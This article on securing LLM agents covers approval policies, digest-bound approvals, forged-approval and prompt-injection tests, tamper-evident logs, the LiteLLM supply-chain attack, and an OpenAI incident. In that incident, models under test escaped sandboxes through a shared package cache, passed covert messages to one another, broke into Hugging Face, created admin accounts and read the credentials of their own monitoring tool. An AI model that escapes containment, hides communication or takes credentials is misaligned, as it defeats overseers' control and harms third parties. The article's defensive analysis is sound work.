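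Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that cover a whole tool and rules that cover only some of its commands. The rule `RunAzCliWriteCommands` covers every Azure command that changes something, while `RunKubectlReadCommand(kubectl get *)` covers only commands that match the pattern in brackets. The service checks "deny" rules first, then "allow", then "ask". Any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation, and it takes priority over an administrator's "ask" rule. A user who is tired of approving requests could therefore allow all of `RunAzCliWriteCommands` and no longer be asked to approve Azure changes in that conversation.

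A "deny" rule still applies, because only an administrator can set one and no "allow" rule can override it. A hook can override a "deny" rule, but the service logs each time this happens.

Other agent frameworks are no stricter by default. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three frameworks. All three could limit which tools were visible to an agent, but none checked argument values by default.

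The rule `bash(az * delete *)` matches the text of an Azure delete command, so it would not recognise a PowerShell script that deletes files with a different command. In Samaddar's demonstration, a safety check treated `Remove-Job`, which clears a background job, as a delete operation and blocked it. The agent could still force a process to stop once Samaddar had approved the action.

Even the exact text of a command may not determine what it does. One of Microsoft's examples allows `kubectl apply -f deploy.yaml`, which applies the settings in a file to a Kubernetes cluster. If the agent edits the file after somebody approves the command, the same command makes a different change. The approval therefore has to cover the file's contents too.

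### What an approval should bind

An approval is safest when it applies to only one situation. The table uses the command that stopped the two processes. The expiry time is illustrative.

| The approval names | In this repair | What could happen if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who asked, and the engineer who approved | Someone without the right to stop processes uses the agent to do it |
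| Agent | This agent's managed identity | A different agent uses the approval |
| Session | The incident that began at 16:16 | The agent uses it again in next week's incident |
| Exact arguments | The script that stops processes 3164 and 2776 | The agent substitutes another script |
| Target | `sre-demo-vm`, in one subscription | The script runs on a different machine |
| Expiry | Five minutes after approval | The agent acts after conditions have changed |
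| Number of uses | One | A retry repeats the action |

Expiry matters in this example because Windows reuses process numbers. Samaddar approved the command about a minute after the agent identified the processes. If the command had run half an hour later, number 3164 might have belonged to a healthy program, and the unchanged script would have stopped it.

The limit on uses has to apply to the approval itself, not just to each token. Shah and Kathrotia explain that an agent may retry an action, hand it to another agent or resume after a crash, and receive a new single-use token each time, so one approval can lead to several executions. The component that issues the tokens has to keep a permanent count for each approval.

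*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language with approvals of this kind. In the main example, an agent may email a report summary to Alice once. The system rejects an edited summary sent under the old approval, and it also rejects a second attempt to send. It uses up the approval before calling the mail tool, so a failed attempt counts too. This prevents duplicate emails, but the agent must ask the reviewer for a new approval if a brief network fault stops the first one from sending.

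Exact approvals also produce more requests, because an agent needs new approval even to correct a typo. That seems acceptable for stopping processes or changing firewalls, but excessive for reading logs.

None of these fields shows that the action is right. Under Samaddar's instructions, a PowerShell process counted as suspicious if it had used more than 60 seconds of processor time. Windows counts that time from when the process starts, so a healthy script that had run for days could also exceed the limit. Microsoft's plan to consider evidence addresses this problem, but an approval screen can already help by showing the evidence next to the command.

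### Testing approvals that cover exact bytes

Two experiments from September 2026 measured the effect of controls like these. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) divided the work so that no component could both propose and approve an action. A planner drafts the action. A policy gate then applies 17 fixed rules, without a language model, and allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

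When the gate approves a script, it computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the script's exact bytes. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the script and refuses to run it if the bytes have changed. It also marks the approval as used.

Jing added both features after earlier versions failed tests. One version checked only the description of the action, and in two of seven tests in which the script changed after approval, the altered script ran and deleted a decoy file. With the digest check, the altered script did not run in any of the seven tests. Another version let an attacker reuse some old approvals.

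The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults. The disguises include unusual ways of writing a file path and commands hidden in another programming language. Jing left out five disguised operations that Windows could not have run, which leaves 117 in the main comparison.

| Controls | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks completed |
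|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 100% |
| Rules that match the command's text | 43.6% | 100% |
| Full design without the digest check | 30.8% | 100% |
| Digest check added | 30.8% | 100% |
| Operating-system sandbox added | 7.7% | 79.6% raw, 88.9% corrected |

The digest check raised the share of attacks on approvals that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to disguised commands, which do not depend on changing a file after approval. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 disguised attacks that the gate had let through. Separating the roles is therefore a poor substitute for a sandbox, as Jing acknowledges.

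The two completion figures come from the same 54 tasks. Jing used a simulation of the sandbox, which refused 11 tasks, so 43 succeeded (79.6%). A review found that five of the refusals were read-only operations that the simulation had misclassified as writes. The real sandbox allows those, so the total rises to 48 (88.9%). In the other six cases, the gate allowed the task but the sandbox did not, mainly because the two had different lists of folders where the agent could write. Matching the lists should recover some of these tasks.

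The corrected figure is probably closer to the truth, but the simulation also made mistakes in the other direction. Jing tested some of the attacks on the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result had an effect. The simulation had predicted that five different attacks would have an effect, although its overall rate of 7.7% was close to the real rate of 7.6%. The real sandbox also let an agent delete a file outside its workspace if the file was on another disk volume.

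As a baseline, Jing instructed three language models to require approval before dangerous actions, and used no other control. Each model judged 150 cases five times. By majority vote, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

These figures make the models look worse than they are, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. A model that followed the instruction and asked a person would therefore count as having failed. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against relying on a prompt. Even at the setting that should produce the least variation, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

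### Forged approvals and a stolen signing key

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the component that approves tasks. In their system, a supervisor passes each task to a researcher, then to a validator that approves or rejects it, and finally to an executor that can change a database of 1,000 email records. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

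The executor could verify a signed token, valid for one task and one use, to confirm that the approval came from someone with the signing key. It could also look up whether policy allows the action on that data, regardless of the validator's decision.

In the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. All the unsafe tasks ran when neither check was in place, and none ran when both were, even though the attacker still controlled the validator.

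In a further test, run once, Safin and colleagues tried each check separately and gave the attacker the signing key. The policy check stopped every unsafe task, while the signed token stopped none because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. A signature proves where an approval came from, but not that the action is permitted. It can still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but they did not measure this.

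The perfect score depends on having the right policy. In the main test, the policy check used the same labels that defined which tasks were unsafe. A policy the team wrote by hand without using the labels worked equally well, but it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a correct policy keeps working after the validator fails, but writing one for thousands of Azure resources is harder.

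The second attack put a fake approval into a document that the researcher agent retrieved. The validator, a Gemma 4 model, approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without the other checks. But the fake approval also caused it to reject about half of the safe tasks.

Adding a model that removed fake approvals from the text cut these wrong rejections from 49.1% to 7.4%. Without the suspicious text, the validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, which the executor's checks then had to stop. A filter that makes an agent more useful can therefore make its judgement slightly worse, which is acceptable only if something else makes the final decision.

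### A log that the agent cannot rewrite

Azure SRE Agent sends its records to Application Insights, a monitoring service in the customer's Azure account. Microsoft's auditing guide lists nine types of event, including each tool call with its arguments and result, each Azure command, and each approval or rejection. Shared identifiers connect the events of one request, so an investigator can follow the database repair from the alert to the firewall rule.

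Approvals and rejections are as important to record as actions. A log of actions alone would show that the agent had opened the database to the network, but not whether anyone had approved it. If an engineer rejects a dangerous command, the record of that decision is the only evidence that the agent proposed it.

The log is trustworthy only if the agent cannot change it. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent with the Contributor role on a resource group can manage everything in that group. Customers should therefore keep the Application Insights resource in a different group. They also need to limit who can read it, because the results of tool calls may contain secrets.

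Hash chaining makes later changes to a log visible because each record includes a digest of the one before it, so editing or removing an old entry breaks the chain at that point. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every digest, so the owner should regularly copy the latest digest to another system. Shah and Kathrotia found that each such record in their own software typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond and used about 500 bytes of storage.

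Shah and Kathrotia also tested how many faults a log of tool calls reveals. They ran 240 agent tasks and planted a fault in half of them, such as an approval used twice or a user's restriction that disappeared when the harness summarised the conversation. Tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. Records that also covered approvals, memory and summaries revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms. They chose faults that their records could capture, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

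A log can also lose entries without an attacker. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. Making each program wait its turn reduced the loss to zero but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Jing's software also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so it needed a separate check to count them.

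## When the trusted part is breached

Moving secrets out of the sandbox puts them all in one trusted place, which becomes the best target in the system. NVIDIA's table of break-ins lists none of the company's own protections as still working once an attacker controls the control plane. In March 2026, attackers poisoned LiteLLM, a gateway where many companies keep their model-provider keys. In July, OpenAI lost control of a package cache that its research sandboxes shared.

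### A gateway full of provider keys

LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests from a company's applications to dozens of model providers. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) explains that an administrator stores the company's provider keys in LiteLLM and gives each application a "virtual key". When a request arrives, LiteLLM checks the virtual key, applies spending and rate limits, and forwards the request with the provider key. Browser Use's control plane does much the same for model calls.

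Clark, of the security firm Sysdig, writes that a single entry in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and an Amazon credential. An expert quoted by SC Media says the gateway also holds the prompts and replies.

Developers can also install LiteLLM as a Python package, without running it as a central gateway. The March attack reached companies through that package.

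### The poisoned releases of 24 March

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both appear to have contained a program that collected secrets from the machine and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. It looked for:

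- environment variables, where many applications keep their API keys
- SSH keys
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts
- Kubernetes tokens, which control clusters of servers
- database passwords

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough for it to run, as Willison (2026) pointed out on the day.

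Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. The AI firm FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The incident report (2026) from PyPI, which runs the index, gives more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes but does not explain the difference. A company deciding whether to replace its keys should use the longest window. LiteLLM itself advises checking any installation made before 16:00 that day. The number of affected machines is probably lower than either download count, because an automated build system may download the same package many times.

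Whether a company was hit depended largely on whether it had pinned its packages to exact versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image did this and was safe, as was its hosted service. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. This fits the download figures, since 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes is about 780 a minute, or about 46% of LiteLLM's normal 1,700 installations a minute.

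A company could also install LiteLLM without choosing it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, which Fortune (2026) describes as a supplier of training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

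The figure of 2,500 affected organisations, reported in August, counts those whose files appear in a collection of stolen data, so it measures potential exposure. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 of them and found that 2,085, or 95%, had appeared before 24 March, so LiteLLM's poisoned releases cannot have caused those first exposures. The dates match an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner, through which the attackers also reached LiteLLM.

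### A scanner that could read the release keys

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy to look for known vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons a compromised scanner could do so much damage. Every build step shared one environment. That environment held the credentials for publishing releases as long-lived variables. The build also did not pin Trivy's version, so it accepted a malicious one.

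The build system repeated the mistake in the log-file example, with a scanner in place of the agent. It ran the scanner, which could become malicious, alongside a publishing key that the scanner did not need. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub remained clean throughout, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

Somebody stole a privileged token from the Trivy project in late February. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced the project's credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so an attacker with a credential that still worked may have been able to read the new ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers used the remaining access on 19 March to publish a malicious Trivy release.

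The malware in LiteLLM was found partly by luck. According to SOCRadar, a bug in the malicious code started so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and engineers traced the crashes to the package. The attackers then tried to suppress the warning. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they used a compromised GitHub account to close the public discussion of the malware and made 70 of the company's private repositories public. A project should therefore have a way to warn users that does not depend on accounts an attacker is likely to steal.

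LiteLLM removed the packages, replaced its publishing credentials and the maintainers' accounts, and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It stopped all releases until 30 March, when it published version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments. It now uses short-lived publishing credentials and signs its Docker images so users can check where an image came from.

Users had more work to do. LiteLLM told them to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen and to replace it.

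### Three ways to lose less

The same three measures would have helped in LiteLLM's build system and in a company running the gateway.

| Measure | In the build system | In a company's gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes with separate access | The scanner cannot read the publishing keys | A flaw in the login check or the settings page does not expose the provider keys |
| A key for each tenant or project | A stolen key can publish only one package | A thief gets one customer's key, if the gateway also stores the keys separately |
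| Short-lived credentials | A key copied during a scan soon stops working | A stolen key soon stops working, if the provider offers such keys |

Separate processes would probably have helped most in the build system, where running the scanner in its own environment would have closed this route to the publishing keys. But the processes need to run under different user accounts or on different machines.

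Storing tenant keys separately also limits losses. Suppose a gateway serves 200 customers, each with a monthly budget of $500. If they share one provider key, a thief can spend $100,000 a month, and replacing the key interrupts service for everyone. If the gateway keeps 200 keys in one database, a thief who copies the database can still spend $100,000 a month, although the company can cancel the misused keys one at a time. The monthly loss falls to $500 only if the breached process could read just one customer's key.

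Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can wait before using them. The malicious Trivy release appeared on 19 March and the poisoned LiteLLM packages on 24 March, so the attackers may have held a working publishing key for several days. If the key had expired within an hour, they would have had to use it within that hour. An automated attack could still do that, so short-lived credentials work best alongside a separate environment.

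None of these measures helps much if the malicious code is in the one process that has to hold the keys. A fourth measure, restricting the control plane's egress, would help. A gateway needs to contact its model providers, its database and little else. If a firewall had allowed only those connections, the code could still have read the keys but could not have sent them to the attackers' address. Builders tend to restrict the sandbox's network access and leave the trusted side open, although the trusted side usually needs to reach far fewer hosts.

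### The clean version had a different flaw

In April, LiteLLM disclosed a vulnerability in the gateway itself. According to *Security Update* by Dholakia and Jaffer, it affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6, the last clean version before the attack, and 1.83.0, the clean release that followed.

The flaw was in the code that checks virtual keys. LiteLLM inserted the caller's key directly into a database query, so a caller with no valid key could change the query and read other data. An attacker could reach the virtual keys, the master key, the stored provider credentials and the gateway's environment settings. By default, LiteLLM does not tie a key to a network address, so a stolen key would work from anywhere.

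Clark saw the first attempt to use the flaw 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database. The requests directly targeted the three tables with the most valuable secrets. Clark saw no sign that anyone used a stolen key afterwards.

Pinning a version protects a company from a malicious new release but also preserves any flaw in the old one. PyPI suggests a compromise called a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores releases less than, say, three days old, with an exception for security fixes. A cooldown would have worked in both incidents, because the poisoned packages disappeared within hours and the fix was available by 20 April, more than five days before the first attempt Clark observed.

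### One cache for many sandboxes

OpenAI's July incident began in an environment for training and testing models, which had no single vault of provider keys. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run got its own container, and some tests measured how well a model could attack software, with the usual safeguards switched off.

The containers had no direct internet access. Because agents often have to install software, OpenAI let the containers use an internal package cache, a server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. Allowing downloads only through the cache looks like good mediation, because one trusted component handles them all. The cache ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

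In July, models being tested reached the internet through flaws in the shared cache, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The shared credential had already weakened the separation between containers by letting agents in different runs leave files where others could read them. From May, agents used the cache as a message board, without exploiting a flaw. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators found 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages there.

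A separate read-only credential for each run would have closed the easiest channel between runs and let investigators match each request to a run. Builders could also split the cache into one server that downloads approved packages and another, with no internet connection, that serves the copies to the sandboxes. An attacker who took over the second server would still need another way to reach the internet.

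### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the run need not stop |
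| 5 July | After the cache failed, responders found that an intruder had administrator access to it | Took the cache offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | Engineers had a rebuilt cache running | Reported a flaw to JFrog and resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity by the cache's accounts | Investigated, and began stopping the tests that evening |

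On 27 June, the monitoring raised an alert, and the responders correctly connected the scan to a test that was using the cache to pass messages and get into the network. The run continued because of a later decision. Better records, such as the hash-chained logs discussed for Azure SRE Agent, would not have changed that decision.

The decision is easier to understand in a team that tests hacking skills, because its tests are supposed to produce attacks and an alert about one is easily explained. A more useful rule would allow attacks on the practice machine but stop the run after any attack on a shared service, whatever the reason for it.

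The shutdown on 5 July dealt with the flaw that responders had found. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could make. But the rebuilt cache, which came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, was the same product in the same position, connected to both hostile sandboxes and the outside world. The models got back onto the internet through a different weakness less than 47 hours later. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant.

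Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The companies linked the models to the break-in on 20 July, when credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew were stolen. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's cache server during its investigation.

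Delay also caused harm on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool.

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of an alert from the system that monitors its models' reasoning and actions. If those staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. If these targets had been met for the alert on 19 July, the tests would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

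The new rule would also have changed the outcome on 27 June, because it requires a pause when an alert is real, and the responders had established that this one was. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which seems right when an unnecessary pause means losing a few hours of testing.

### Layers that fail separately

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Agents had also copied the key that signs administrator credentials, so they could have made new credentials. OpenAI therefore began rebuilding the affected systems and removed the package cache from the research environment.

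The new design, which OpenAI described in August, assumes that an attacker may take over any single part:

- **Virtual machines.** High-risk code runs in a virtual machine instead of a container.
- **Two network layers.** One set of rules applies at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster. Neither the workload nor a compromised service should be able to change them.
- **Hardened shared services.** OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any service that sandboxes can still reach.
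- **Rapid shutdown.** Staff will be able to stop all runs of a particular test or type of agent at once. OpenAI was still building this tool when it published the report.

The third change matters most for this incident. OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but they allowed connections to the cache, and the cache could reach the internet. A second firewall that also allowed connections to the cache would have made no difference.

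Two layers are also independent only if no single administrator can change both. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer fails to stop one escape attempt in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail in one attempt out of 10,000. Now suppose that in one attempt out of 500, the attacker obtains an administrator's credential that switches off both layers. Escapes then succeed about once in 476 attempts, or 21 times as often, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from that credential. The problem arose in practice on 19 July, when agents gained administrator rights over a cluster and read credentials for the tool that was supposed to detect them.

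The sandbox rules, the cluster rules and the monitoring should each have their own administrator credentials, stored in different places. A small company that finds this tedious can get part of the benefit by using its cloud provider's firewall as the second layer and sending its logs to an account where the control plane can add entries but not change or delete them.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight, and the page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

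### Does a control plane only move the risk?

One could reasonably object that these incidents undermine the whole design, because if attackers can breach the control plane, moving the secrets there only gives them a different and more valuable target.

How much a central store adds to the damage from a control plane breach depends on the secret. If every sandbox would otherwise hold the same company-wide provider key, stealing it from any one of 1,000 sandboxes is as bad as stealing it from the control plane. Keeping the only copy in the control plane makes the worst case no worse and removes 1,000 places to steal the key from. For users' OAuth tokens, a central store does make the worst case worse, because a sandbox would hold one person's token but the control plane holds everyone's. Those tokens are therefore the strongest candidates for separate encryption keys and separate processes.

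The likelihood of a breach depends on how much code has to be trusted, who can send it requests, and what kind of input it interprets.

| | Size | Who can send it input | What it has to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with keys on its own machine | The harness, the model and everything the agent installs | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Free text and code |
| LiteLLM gateway | Support for dozens of providers, settings pages, budgets and all their dependencies | Anyone who can connect to it | Structured requests |
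| OpenAI's package cache | A large third-party server | Every sandbox with the shared credential | Packages in many formats, and requests to fetch more |
| Small credential broker | A token check, a list of hosts, a header and a log | Sandboxes with a valid session token | Structured requests |

The type of input makes the biggest difference. The NCSC's guidance on prompt injection contrasts it with SQL injection, the class of flaw that LiteLLM had in April. Sending the query and the caller's text to the database separately completely fixes SQL injection, and LiteLLM closed its hole this way in version 1.83.7. There is no equivalent fix for a model that reads a stranger's instructions. Moving the secrets therefore takes them out of a component that nobody knows how to fix and into one that engineers can fix, provided they find the flaw before an attacker does.

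Exposure is the easiest of the three to reduce. Clark advises against connecting an AI gateway directly to the internet. On an internal network, an attacker would have needed a way in before exploiting the April flaw. A sandbox can provide that way in, so a gateway that serves sandboxes should reject any request without a valid session token before doing anything else. The settings page belongs in a separate service because whoever takes over that page can change the rules, which is also why OpenClaw's control page was dangerous.

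In both incidents, the trusted component was too large. Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely, and both LiteLLM and Artifactory are far too big for that. Willison noted in July that a single Artifactory release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Dependencies and build tools also add to the amount of code that must be trusted. In practice, LiteLLM's trusted code included a scanner made by another company.

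A builder can keep the critical part small by splitting the control plane. The process that holds the keys needs to check a token, compare the destination with a list, add the key and write a log entry. Budgets, settings pages and support for unusual providers can run elsewhere, without access to the keys. The process with the keys may need only a few thousand lines of code, which one engineer can read in a few days.

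The package cache was part of the control plane, because it accepted requests from hostile sandboxes and had network access that they lacked. Most teams would probably not have listed it as a trusted component, because its job was to supply software. The same can be true of log collectors, file stores and test databases. A team can find them by listing every service that a sandbox can contact, then checking what each one can reach.
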